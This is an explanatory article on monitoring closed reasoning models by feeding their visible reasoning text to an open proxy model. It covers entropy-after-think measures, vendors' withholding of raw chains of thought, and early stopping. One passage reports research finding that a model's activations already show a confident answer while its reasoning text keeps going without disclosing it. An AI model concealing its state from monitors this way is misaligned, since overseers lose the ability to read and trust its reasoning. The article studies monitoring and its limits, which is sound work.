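# Monitoring a Closed Reasoning Model Through Its Visible Reasoning Text with an Open Proxy Model

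## Reasoning text, closed models and open proxies

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Companies that sell access to the strongest of these models give customers text but withhold nearly everything else, including the probabilities behind each word and the model's internal numbers. Some also withhold part of the text. Customers therefore have little to measure if they want to know whether the model is likely to be right, or whether it has already worked out its answer and is adding to the bill by continuing to write. They can instead pass the text to another model, which they run themselves and can measure in full, and act on those measurements. The company's model is called a closed model, or black-box model, and the open model that reads its text is called a proxy model, or proxy.

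### How a reasoning model gets to an answer

A reasoning model asked what twelve pencils cost at 2 euros for three might write, "Twelve pencils make four groups of three. Four times two is eight. Let me check that." It may check once or several times before it writes an end-of-thinking marker, a special symbol that separates the reasoning from the answer. It then writes the answer, "8 euros". Everything before the marker is the reasoning text, also called the chain of thought or the trace.

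Reasoning text is ordinary model output that markers set apart from the answer. The software developer Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, illustrates this with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. Markers label one stretch of the output as analysis and the next as final, and a parser sends the analysis into a separate stream. One program for running DeepSeek's open model turns thinking off by inserting the closing marker itself before the model writes anything, so the model goes straight to its answer. Anyone who runs an open model can also insert the marker partway through the reasoning, and several methods for reading a proxy depend on this.

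Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) write this in *EAT* as f(C; θ) = **p**, where C is the text so far, θ stands for the model, and **p** is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to C and repeats the process. After "Four times two is", the token "eight" might have a probability of 0.97, with the rest spread over many thousands of other tokens. After "Let me", the probabilities are more even, since "check", "verify" and "see" are all plausible.

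The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product soon becomes tiny as the string gets longer, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A token with probability 0.97 has a log-probability of about −0.03 and one with probability 0.2 has about −1.61, so the two in a row have a log-probability of about −1.64.

Real reasoning text is much longer than the pencil example, often more than 5,000 tokens. In one example, Wang and colleagues asked an open DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters for the first seven digits of pi. The model wrote 3.141592 in its first paragraph, then continued for more than ten further paragraphs, spending much of them on whether the 3 counts as one of the seven digits. A customer using a paid service would have to wait for all of this text and pay for it.

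### What an outsider can measure

An outsider may have access to a model's text, its log-probabilities, or its activations, which are the internal numbers a model computes while it processes text. People cannot interpret activations just by looking at them, so researchers use a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from them. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes how one research group built such a probe. The group sampled several answers to each question, marked every answer right or wrong, and trained the classifier to predict from the activations whether the model knew the answer. Probes usually need marked examples, and they may fail on kinds of sentence that those examples did not cover.

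The AUROC is a common measure of how well a probe, or any other score, separates good cases from bad. Suppose two correct answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Anyone who downloads an open model has access to all three levels. With a closed model, an outsider can count only on the text, and log-probabilities have been offered and later withdrawn. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* that Google's interface would return the probability of each chosen token and of its top alternatives. J_Kvt later asked on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, why newer models returned no log-probabilities,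 and was told that this was intended and applied to all 3.X models. Anthropic lists the log-probabilities field as ignored in its guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software library.

OpenAI's case is less clear. A thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. Users there obtained some from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 by turning reasoning off, but that leaves no reasoning to monitor. For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists effort settings from low to max, with no option to turn reasoning off. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka and Garnier, 2025) observes that even when closed interfaces provide log-probabilities, they typically cover only a few top candidates per token, whereas an open model gives the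 full list.

*Beyond Training* (2026), which rates the feasibility of technical mechanisms for AI governance, found no vendor that offers monitoring of internal activations through its interface.

Auditors and government testers may get more access than ordinary customers by agreement. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts their access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, and classes both log-probabilities and activations as grey-box. It also explains that log-probabilities let an evaluator estimate directly how often a model would succeed, without running it repeatedly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes reasoning text and logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, in the lowest of its four levels of audit. So an auditor with a contract may not need a proxy for some of this information, though an ordinary customer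 does.

### From text to decision

The arrangement is a chain of four steps.

1. The closed model writes. The outsider receives its reasoning text, either at the end or piece by piece.
2. The proxy reads. The outsider's software gives the proxy the same question and the same text, as if the proxy had written the text itself.
3. The software takes a number from the proxy, such as a log-probability, a measure of how spread out its next-token list is, or the output of a probe.
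4. A rule turns the number into a decision: stop the closed model, let it go on, or call a person.

In the pencil example, the closed model may have written "Four times two is eight." The software adds an end-of-thinking marker to the proxy's copy of this text and checks the proxy's probabilities for what comes next. If the proxy gives "8" a probability of 0.99 and the stopping threshold is 0.95, the software stops the closed model's reasoning and prompts it for the answer.

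A proxy can also inform decisions other than when to stop reasoning. An experiment in *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) used a proxy's attention and internal representations to choose which reasoning steps to keep. The model that wrote the reasoning then received the filtered text and stated its confidence in its answer. On all four test sets, this confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than confidence based on the full text. The experiment used open models but treated them as closed. Proxies are often small, but this one had 32 billion parameters, four times as many as those models.

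Using a proxy this way differs from asking another model for its judgement. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) looked for false statements in text by GPT-3. They had GPT-3 write about the same subject 20 more times, asked ChatGPT whether each new version supported a given sentence, and counted the "No" replies. They did not use ChatGPT's probabilities, so a closed model was sufficient. A proxy as meant here has to be open, because the useful quantity does not appear in its written output. The two approaches can overlap. Wang and colleagues suggest asking a small model whether the reasoning is sufficient and then reading the probability of its reply.

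Whichever number the software takes, it describes the state of the proxy after reading the text, not the state of the closed model. This is easy to miss because the algorithm of Wang and colleagues makes the proxy optional and uses the same formula either way. Without a proxy, the formula measures the reasoning model itself.

The proxy's confidence in an answer can differ widely from the closed model's. In the pencils example, the sum is so easy that a decent proxy may put 0.9 on "8" before the closed model has written anything, so that probability reflects only the proxy and the sum. On a hard problem, the closed model may have the answer while the proxy cannot follow the argument. The reasoning text can also lag behind the confidence of the model writing it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared language models that read reasoning text with probes on the writing model's activations. It identified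 stretches where the probe could already decode the model's strong confidence in an answer, but the model kept producing tokens without disclosing it. A proxy has only the text, so it cannot be relied on to detect that confidence.

The proxy's number can still be useful, just as a thermometer on the balcony helps people decide what to wear even though it doesn't directly measure the temperature in the next street. But for each use, someone has to check that the number correlates with what the outsider cares about.

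### Where the idea came from

An early check of this kind, by Manakul and colleagues, gave discouraging results. GPT-3's interface still returned probabilities, so they could compare GPT-3's own probabilities with those of a proxy that read the same text. They took 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3 and labeled all 1,908 sentences by hand; 73% contained something false. They scored each method at detecting these sentences by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random scores would get 73.0. GPT-3's own probabilities reached 87.5 at best. Meta's open model LLaMA, used as the proxy, reached 80.9 at best and only 75.4 with the plain average log-probability. Other open models scored close to chance. Asking ChatGPT to judge the sentences in words scored 93.4, though that method also used the 20 extra samples.

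Their explanation is that models differ in style. A proxy can assign a low probability to an ordinary word because it would have phrased the sentence differently, so the log-probability reflects the phrasing as well as the facts.

Later in 2023, in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar avoided the problem of style by not showing the proxy any of the closed model's text. They wanted to know how far to trust GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions from twelve test sets. GPT-4 gave an answer and, when asked, a confidence between 0 and 1. Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, answered the same question separately, and they used the probability it gave its own answer as the confidence in GPT-4's answer.

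Their main measure, which they call AUC, is a system's average accuracy as it goes from answering only the few questions it is most confident about to answering all of them. This is different from AUROC. The baseline is 73.5%, GPT-4's accuracy on all the questions, because random confidence would give that score.

| Source of the confidence in GPT-4's answer | AUC (chance 73.5%) | AUROC (chance 0.5) |
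|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.650 |
| Llama 2's probability | 82.1% | 0.657 |
| Both, in a weighted average | 83.4% | 0.699 |
| GPT-4's stated confidence, with repeated sampling | 82.8% | 0.719 |
| Repeated sampling and Llama 2 | 84.6% | 0.741 |

The best result, 84.6%, therefore depends a good deal on sampling GPT-4 several times. Llama 2's probabilities alone were hardly better than GPT-4's stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones, at least by AUROC. They helped more when averaged with GPT-4's stated confidence, because GPT-4 gave exactly 0.9 for half of the questions, which left those questions tied. Llama 2's probabilities broke the ties, and giving them a weight of 0.1% in the average was enough to bring the AUC to 83.0%.

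Shrivastava and colleagues found that Llama 2 and GPT-4 tended to fail on the same questions, which may explain why Llama 2's confidence helps predict GPT-4's mistakes. The correlation between their right and wrong answers was 0.39, compared with 0.19 for a smaller Llama 2, whose confidence also predicted GPT-4's correctness less well. A model can identify a hard question without being able to answer it. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that a weaker open model can estimate the "internal confidences" of a stronger closed one, but their data don't show this. They tested whether Llama 2's probability was associated with GPT-4 being right, and nobody outside OpenAI could see GPT-4's internal confidence. Geng and colleagues think the approach assumes that the two models are roughly alike inside and needs more work to validate it.

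These results cover 2023 models and short answers. In 2025, Wang and colleagues extended the idea to reasoning models. They give a proxy the closed model's unfinished reasoning, followed by an end-of-thinking marker, and measure the proxy's uncertainty about the next token, which they call Entropy After Think (EAT). They used a proxy with 1.5 billion parameters to decide when to stop a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and a locally run proxy with 4 billion parameters to do the same for Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

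## How much reasoning text closed models release

The experiment with Claude 3.7 was possible because Anthropic returned that model's full reasoning text to customers. Anthropic does not do this for its newer models. Ordinary customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now get a summary at most, and for nearly all current models they have to request it.

### What a customer receives in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold raw reasoning text, according to their developer guides. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that the text a customer sees is "never the raw chain of thought", whatever the display setting. OpenAI offers summaries, but may ask an organization to verify itself before it can get them from the latest models. Google returns only summaries.

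| Company | Guide as of | Reasoning text by default | On request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25 November 2026 | None on 14 of the 19 models listed, a summary on the other 5 | Summary |
| OpenAI | 22 November 2026 | None | Summary, on models that support it |
| Google | 6 September 2026 | None | Summary |

All three companies also send reasoning in encrypted form. Anthropic calls its encrypted copy a signature. Neither the customer's software nor a proxy model can read it, but the software sends it back with the next message, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes one interface that always sends the encrypted part but may send an empty summary, for instance when the model has reasoned very little.

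No current model from the three companies returns its raw reasoning text to ordinary customers, with the possible exception of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An undated page from Amazon's cloud service AWS, *Differences in thinking across model versions*, still lists that model as returning its full reasoning. But the oldest models in Anthropic's November list are from the Claude 4.5 generation, so 3.7 may no longer be in service.

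### From full text to summaries

OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o-series models from the start. In early 2025, Anthropic returned Claude 3.7's reasoning in full, and Google showed the raw thoughts of Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Studio, its website for developers. Both companies switched to summaries in May 2025.

Developers who used Google's models were angry. In a forum thread called *Massive Regression*, one explained that the raw text had let them see and correct the model's misreadings of a request, and that with summaries they had to guess. VentureBeat quotes others who had used the text to find out why a model failed, or to tune agents that carry out long tasks. A Google employee conceded in the forum thread that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts and check the model's assumptions.

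Google's public explanation was mostly about its consumer app. Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change "purely cosmetic" and said that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app. That is a fair reason to simplify the app, but it does little to address the needs of developers who were reading the thoughts. Kilpatrick acknowledged that developers had uses for raw thoughts and said Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio.

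Google's API began returning summaries of the model's reasoning at about the time the raw thoughts disappeared from the AI Studio website. Software that feeds a proxy needs text from an API, and Google's had previously returned no reasoning, so the change made some reasoning text available to proxies.

Anthropic made its change with Claude 4, announcing at launch that a smaller model would condense long reasoning. It said this was needed only about 5% of the time because most reasoning was short enough to show in full. Customers who needed the raw text every time could ask the sales team for a "Developer Mode".

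By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 returned no reasoning text unless the customer asked for a summary, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. Claude 3.7 still returned all of its reasoning text, and customers with a rare need for the full text of a Claude 4 model could contact sales. By November, every newer model also returned no reasoning text by default.

Anthropic has given several reasons for limiting the reasoning text it shows. In May 2025 it said it wanted to "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025). Dataconomy reported that Anthropic also wanted to protect its "competitive advantages". In April 2026 Boris Cherny, who works on the coding tool Claude Code, posted as bcherny that the tool hid reasoning because most people don't look at it, and that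 skipping the summaries made it faster.

The best explanation for the encryption is that it hinders distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's output to copy its abilities. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes distillation as an industrial business run through thousands of fake accounts, and warns that the copies can gain a model's abilities without its safeguards. It adds that reasoning can contain private information, which encryption protects if someone leaks a transcript. OpenAI also lists protection against distillation among the reasons its service discards some encrypted reasoning. If distillation is the main worry, companies seem unlikely to release raw reasoning text again, because a stronger model's reasoning is more valuable to copy.

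Summaries also make poor records. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, the developer McCanna reports that he checked his local session logs for the model's reasoning and found a 600-character signature but no reasoning text. He warns other developers to understand this before promising anyone an audit trail.

Some researchers think users lost less than they believe. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of AI at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that most people can't make sense of the raw text, and that DeepSeek's R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. He expects summaries to be easier to understand but doubts they reflect what the model did. A proxy model doesn't need the easier version because it can process 30 pages of repetitive text in seconds, and a summary that leaves out the repetition may also leave out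 the evidence that the closed model was stuck.

### What a summary does to a proxy

Anthropic uses a different model from the one the customer chose to summarize the reasoning. Parts of the summary can arrive before the reasoning is finished, and the reasoning model never receives the summary. OpenAI also refers to separate summarizers, which vary by model. The proxy therefore reads a second model's summary of what the closed model wrote.

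Customers pay for the full reasoning even when they see only a summary, which is free. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* gives an example in which 312 of a response's 348 billed output tokens were reasoning. When a response is streamed, this breakdown arrives only at the end, so software monitoring the summary has no exact running count of reasoning tokens for estimating what it could save by stopping early.

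How much of the working survives varies. Anthropic's guide shows a summary for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 that keeps every line of the calculation:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147  
462 = 3 × 147 + 21  
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

OpenAI's example summary, for a question about the capital of France, is about 75 words long. It gives Paris in the first sentence, and most of the rest is about how brief and charming the answer should be. A proxy could follow this summary about as well as raw reasoning text.

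Missing steps can raise or lower the proxy's confidence. In the pencil example, the closed model wrote, "Four times two is eight. Let me check that." If a summarizer turned this into "Working out the price of the pencils", the proxy would have to calculate the price itself. If the summarizer wrote "The price is 8 euros", the proxy would put nearly all its probability on 8, although the closed model was still checking. The closed model's reasoning is the same in both cases, so the difference in confidence comes from the summarizer.

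Summaries also change the wording of the reasoning. A proxy's log-probabilities depend partly on phrasing, so they carry even less information about the closed model when the phrasing is the summarizer's. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which mark hesitation in raw text, may disappear. On older Claude models, the first few lines of a summary are also more detailed than the rest, so a proxy's confidence might shift where the detail drops off even if the underlying reasoning has not changed.

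The text can also arrive late. Anthropic warned in its October 2025 guide that reasoning text might arrive in large chunks, with delays between them. Google sends rolling summaries, each covering a bit more of the reasoning. If the summary runs 500 tokens behind the closed model, then by the time the proxy has enough text to stop the model, the customer already owes for 500 tokens that the summaries have not yet covered.

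No published test appears to have used a proxy to read such summaries, so it is unknown whether the methods in the following sections work on them. The Claude 3.7 experiment used full reasoning text, so its results don't carry over to current Claude models. A test would not be hard to set up. A second model could summarize an open model's reasoning as it is written, and researchers could compare the proxy's readings on the full text and the summary.

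### What a user can do after deciding to stop

Suppose the proxy works anyway and its number crosses the threshold. In the pencil example, the software then stopped the closed model and prompted it for the answer. Today's closed models are easy to stop, but prompting them for the answer after that is mostly impossible.

A user can cut the stream by closing the connection, but is left with part of a summary and no answer. This saves money only if the company's server also stops generating, which the user would have to check on the bill.

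The other familiar controls have to be set before the model starts. Anthropic and OpenAI let the user cap the total number of reasoning and answer tokens. The cap is strict and stops the model even if it hasn't finished. OpenAI warns that a response can hit the cap before any visible text appears, in which case the user pays for the reasoning but gets no answer. It suggests allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first.

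Effort settings are a looser control. Anthropic's run from low to max, OpenAI's from none to max and Google's from minimal to high, though not every model accepts every level. Anthropic describes effort as soft guidance that doesn't guarantee a particular token count. Anthropic and OpenAI let users change the effort partway through a conversation on some models, but the change applies to the next response, not to reasoning already under way. Google's older Gemini 2.5 models take a token budget instead, which they may exceed.

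To get an answer from partial reasoning, a user would have to return the unfinished reasoning to the model, close it, and let the model continue. Anthropic's interface does not allow this. Claude models from 4.6 onward reject any request in which the user has written the beginning of the model's reply, and earlier models reject such requests when thinking is on. The user also cannot send back part of a reasoning block, because Anthropic uses a signature to verify that the reasoning is Claude's own. In a stream, the signature arrives just before the block ends, so a user who stops the stream earlier never receives it.

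When a response hits its cap soon after a tool call, Anthropic's instructions are to return everything unchanged and then add a new message. A placeholder may take the place of unfinished work. This lets the model resume its task but doesn't guarantee that it will answer from the reasoning it had reached.

OpenAI comes closest to allowing early exit. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, as of 4 December 2026, describes how a user of the GPT-6 models can send a new instruction, such as "answer now", while a response is running. But the server first finishes the current output item, and a stretch of reasoning is itself an output item, so the instruction would seem to wait until that stretch is over. The model then starts a new response with the same settings, including the effort level. This may help in a long task with many short stretches of reasoning, but it probably comes too late in one long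 stretch of reasoning about a math problem, where early exit should save the most. People using ChatGPT by hand have a similar option. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* describes an "Update" button that adds information during a long answer.

Google's guide offers levels, budgets and encrypted signatures, none of which makes a model answer from reasoning it has only half finished.

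So with these interfaces, early exit usually saves money only if another model supplies the answer. The proxy could supply it, and if it assigns a probability of 0.99 to "8", the user can take 8 as the answer. But on a hard problem, the user was paying for the closed model because they couldn't trust the proxy to solve it.

The user could also paste the question and the partial summary into a new request to the closed model. Suppose the proxy stops the model after 2,000 tokens of reasoning, when it would have written 5,000. If the new request takes another 1,000, the user saves 2,000 tokens, less the cost of the extra input. If the model starts again and writes 5,000, the user pays for 2,000 more tokens than without the proxy. Low effort makes a saving more likely, but Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra don't let the user turn reasoning off completely.

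It is easier to stop a model's actions than its reasoning. When a model asks to use a tool that runs on the customer's side, such as a program that edits a file, it pauses until the customer's software returns a result, so the software can hold the request and call a person. Several recent Claude models can also write a short progress update just before a tool call. Anthropic returns a summary of the update, usually a sentence or two, on what the model found and plans to do next. A proxy can read the summary, but the model wrote the update for the person watching, so it may leave out doubts that would be useful to a monitor.

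### Where raw text remains available

Full reasoning text is available mainly from open models. VentureBeat names DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B as alternatives for companies that want it. A customer who rents such a model from a hosting company may receive its raw text without its activations or full probabilities, so a proxy could be useful. A customer who runs the model directly doesn't need a proxy, though one might still be worth using if it is much smaller and cheaper to query.

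The companies keep access to the raw text. Anthropic's server, for example, has to decrypt a signature to rebuild the model's reasoning. A company could therefore run its own monitors on everything the model wrote, and could also measure the model's activations.

Some outsiders can get raw reasoning text by agreement. Anthropic offered it through its sales team in 2025 and still did so for rare cases in April 2026. McCanna, writing later in 2026, understood that access required an enterprise agreement. Auditors may also get it under contract. These outsiders could run a proxy on the same kind of text that researchers have used in their experiments.

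## Entropy after the end-of-thinking marker as a measure of uncertainty

An outsider who has the raw reasoning text still needs a number that indicates whether more reasoning would change the answer. Wang and colleagues propose a measure called EAT, which computes this number from a single token.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a list of probabilities is. For a next-token list **p** it is

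H(**p**) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

with the sum running over every token in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a proxy reads the pencil question and the first line of reasoning, and its candidates for the price are "8", "6", "24" and "2", with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The four terms in the entropy sum are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 1.28 nats. After another line, the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the entropy falls to about 0.17 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy makes it easier to interpret, because the result is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. That number is about 3.6 after the first line and 1.2 after the second.

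The three unlikely tokens contribute 0.14 of the 0.17. An interface that returns only the top few probabilities can therefore give a misleading entropy, because it omits rare tokens. Wang and colleagues always use the full vocabulary.

Entropy does not depend on which token is most likely. If the proxy assigned a probability of 0.97 to "6", the entropy would still be 0.17, even though 6 euros is the wrong price.

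The highest possible entropy is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so raw values from different models are not quite comparable. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) divides by that maximum to put two models on one scale. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, divide by log 10 instead, cap the result at 1 and subtract it from 1, so a high score means confidence. On their scale, the two pencil cases score 0.44 and 0.93. Anyone who borrows a threshold from a paper has to check which scale the paper uses.

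### One measurement, step by step

EAT is the entropy of the next-token list after the end-of-thinking marker:

EAT = H(f(Q, B, r₁, …, rₙ, E; φ))

Here Q is the question, B is the marker that opens the reasoning, r₁ to rₙ are the reasoning paragraphs so far, E is the end-of-thinking marker, and φ is the proxy model.

1. The software gives the proxy the question and all the reasoning received so far.
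2. It appends the end-of-thinking marker and, for some models, the words "The final answer:".
3. It runs the proxy once to get the next-token list. The proxy doesn't write anything.
4. It computes the entropy of that list.
5. It takes the marker and the extra words off again and waits for more text.

Wang and colleagues repeat this measurement after every paragraph. Measuring every 50, 100 or 200 tokens instead gave curves with the same overall shape, though they were smoother at longer intervals.

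They motivate the formula by information gain, which is the entropy with no reasoning minus the entropy after the reasoning so far. The first entropy is fixed for a given question, so information gain rises by as much as EAT falls. Between the two pencil cases, it rises by 1.11 nats.

Each measurement takes about as much computation as generating one extra token. With 8,000 tokens of context, it took less than 0.1 seconds, assuming the model had already stored its computations for the earlier text, as it does while generating. A proxy has to read each new paragraph first, but it can process the paragraph's tokens in parallel, while a model has to generate them one by one. In the Claude 3.7 experiment, the local proxy finished its calculation well before the next 100 or so tokens arrived, so it added no delay.

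The prefix added in the second step matters for older proxies. With two models from early 2025, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on its own reasoning, EAT was informative only with the prefix. With two later models, it was informative without the prefix. Wang and colleagues still used the prefix with every model in their main experiments because it made EAT track accuracy more closely. The prefix probably helps because models sometimes begin their reply by summarizing their reasoning. Without it, the first token may be "To" or "The", and its entropy reflects a choice between opening phrases.

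The marker may also fail to end the reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted it partway through the reasoning of four open models. The models sometimes kept reasoning and wrote a second marker before they answered. Under one method of choosing where to insert the marker, QwQ-32B did this on 34% of questions on average and Qwen3-14B on only 1%. In a separate analysis of a third model, this never happened when the model ended its reasoning by itself, but it happened about 40% of the time when the inserted marker cut off more than 90% of the reasoning. The token after the marker may then be "Wait", and EAT measures uncertainty about how the reasoning continues. The prefix probably helps here too, since little except an answer can follow "The final answer:".

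### Why one token can be enough, and when it isn't

An answer usually has several tokens, and EAT covers only the first. Wang and colleagues explain the connection by splitting up the entropy of the whole answer. For an answer of N tokens T₁ to T_N after a context C,

H_N(C) = H₁(C) + E[H₁(C, T₁)] + … + E[H₁(C, T₁, …, T_{N−1})]

H₁ is the entropy of the next token alone, and E[…] is an average over the tokens that might have come before it. So the uncertainty about the whole answer is the uncertainty about the first token, which is EAT, plus the average uncertainty about the second token once the first is known, and so on.

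None of the terms can be negative, so EAT can never exceed the entropy of the whole answer. A high EAT therefore guarantees that the proxy is uncertain about the answer, but the proxy can also be uncertain when EAT is low.

Suppose the proxy is evenly split between 120 and 170, and its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. Both answers begin with "1", so the first-token entropy, EAT, is 0. The second digit, "2" or "7", contributes 0.69 nats and the final "0" contributes nothing, so the whole answer has an entropy of 0.69 nats. A proxy that encodes three-digit numbers as single tokens would give an EAT of 0.69 nats for the same uncertainty.

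One token is enough when the competing answers begin with different tokens, as in a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single letter, or the pencil question, where the candidates are "8" and "6".

EAT can also be high when the answer is not in doubt. If the proxy puts all its probability on a price of €8, split evenly between writing "8", "eight" and "€8", EAT is 1.10 nats. The entropy of the whole string has the same problem, because it treats different wordings of one answer as different answers. *LProp* (2026) includes a measure called semantic entropy, which avoids this by grouping sampled answers by meaning, but it uses ten samples. Fixing the answer format in the prompt takes less compute, and Wang and colleagues do that as well.

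EAT is harder to apply to long outputs. Wang and colleagues accept that the first token is a weak guide for code, since a Python program may begin with "import" whether or not the proxy can write the rest. They also tested short tool calls, appending an opening bracket so that the next token would begin the function name. EAT settled at about the time the call became correct, but the model usually had the right call very early and needed little reasoning. Most of the remaining errors were in formatting, such as a date without quotation marks, which the first token of a call cannot reveal.

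### How closely EAT follows accuracy

To test EAT, Wang and colleagues had to know how likely the model was to be right if someone stopped it at a given point. After each paragraph they closed the reasoning, added "Final answer:" and sampled 128 answers from the model that had written the reasoning. They call the share of correct ones Pass@1:

Pass@1 = (number of correct answers) / 128

If 96 of the 128 answers in the pencil example were "8 euros", Pass@1 would be 0.75. Checking the answers requires the correct solution, so Pass@1 is only useful for evaluating a method, not for deciding when to stop. It also requires a lot of computation: generating the reasoning and the sampled answers took more than 20,000 hours of GPU time.

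On questions that the model can solve, Pass@1 typically starts near 0, goes through a period when only some sampled answers are correct, and levels off once nearly all of them are. This often happens early, sometimes within the first 10 to 20% of the token budget, but the model keeps writing, which researchers call overthinking. EAT starts high, falls, and settles at about the point where Pass@1 levels off. Its curve has many small bumps, but it fell much more smoothly when Wang and colleagues looked only at the places in one text where they had marked by hand that the model stated an answer.

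The evidence that the two curves match is mostly plotted examples, though the savings from stopping on EAT, covered in the next section, also support it. Overthinking is well documented, although 10 to 20% seems optimistic. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) cut a 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning at points between 20% and 90% of its length. On problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, about 75% had at least one cut that led to a correct answer, and 36.7% had one in the first half. These figures are somewhat generous, because a model that is guessing gets a new try at each cut. By a stricter measure, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 60.8% of the answers that were correct after full reasoning were already correct after 20% of it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the share was 35.1%.

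Problem difficulty explains much of the variation. In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) had three open models write a complete trial answer after each reasoning step and averaged the entropy over its tokens. The sharp drop in entropy came 30 to 34% of the way through the reasoning on easy problems and 52 to 56% on hard ones. For the model they plot, accuracy was below 20% before the drop and above 60% after it. They aligned the entropy curves at their steepest points before averaging, which would make almost any decline look sudden. The jump in accuracy is more convincing because the alignment used only entropy.

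*Reasoning Theater* found the same split between easy and hard questions. When two large models were cut off at the start of their reasoning, their answers were already highly accurate on general-knowledge questions, which mostly require recall. On GPQA-Diamond, their accuracy began near chance and improved gradually with more reasoning. So EAT may be low from the first paragraph on some questions because they need little reasoning.

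EAT tracks accuracy less well on questions that the model gets wrong. When Pass@1 stayed near 0, EAT usually stayed high and irregular, which still correctly indicated that the answer was unreliable. But on some GPQA-Diamond questions, Pass@1 started fairly high and then fell as further reasoning led the model away from the right answer. In those cases, EAT either never settled or settled only after Pass@1 had peaked.

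The method needs the end-of-thinking marker. Wang and colleagues also measured entropy after an ordinary line break within the reasoning, which takes the same amount of compute, and found no clear relation to Pass@1. They suspect that this entropy depends on whether the model is in the middle of a step or about to start a new one. After "Four times two is eight" and a line break, the next word could be "So", "Let" or "Wait", and the entropy is high even though the price is no longer in doubt. *ETR* (2026) likewise attributes token-by-token changes in entropy mainly to word choice.

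A comparison by Lee and colleagues, who tested three open models on four sets of mathematics problems, supports this. Their confidence signal averages the token probabilities within the latest stretch of reasoning, while their version of EAT first prompts the model for an answer. With the same method for setting thresholds and at most half of the usual tokens, stopping on confidence gave an accuracy of 40.8% and stopping on EAT gave 54.5%, compared with 72.6% for full reasoning.

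### Other measures and their cost

| Measure | What it reads | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|
| EAT | One full next-token list | About one generated token |
| Confidence in a trial answer | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | About five times EAT, for five tokens |
| Distinct answers among K samples | The text of K answers | More than 50 times as long as EAT, even for K = 1 |
| Probe on the writer's activations | Activations, after training on marked examples | Small once trained |

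Yang and colleagues measure the model's confidence in a trial answer. When the model writes a word such as "Wait", they prompt it for an answer and average the probability of the top token at each position. Wang and colleagues tested a shorter version, in which the model writes the most likely token at each of five positions and the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities. On MATH-500, with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this version was about as good as EAT for deciding when to stop.

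A trial answer can reveal uncertainty that EAT does not detect. In the choice between 120 and 170, the three digits have probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 1, and their geometric mean is 0.79. But adding two certain tokens, perhaps a unit and a full stop, raises the mean to 0.87. One uncertain digit therefore affects the score less in a longer trial answer.

Models can also be confident in a wrong answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) discusses evidence that Qwen3 models are overconfident in their trial answers. On MATH-500, stopping the reasoning based on this confidence alone gave lower accuracy than stopping when the model wrote an end-of-thinking marker after the trial answer. EAT may well have the same weakness, including with Claude 3.7, for which the proxy was a Qwen3 model.

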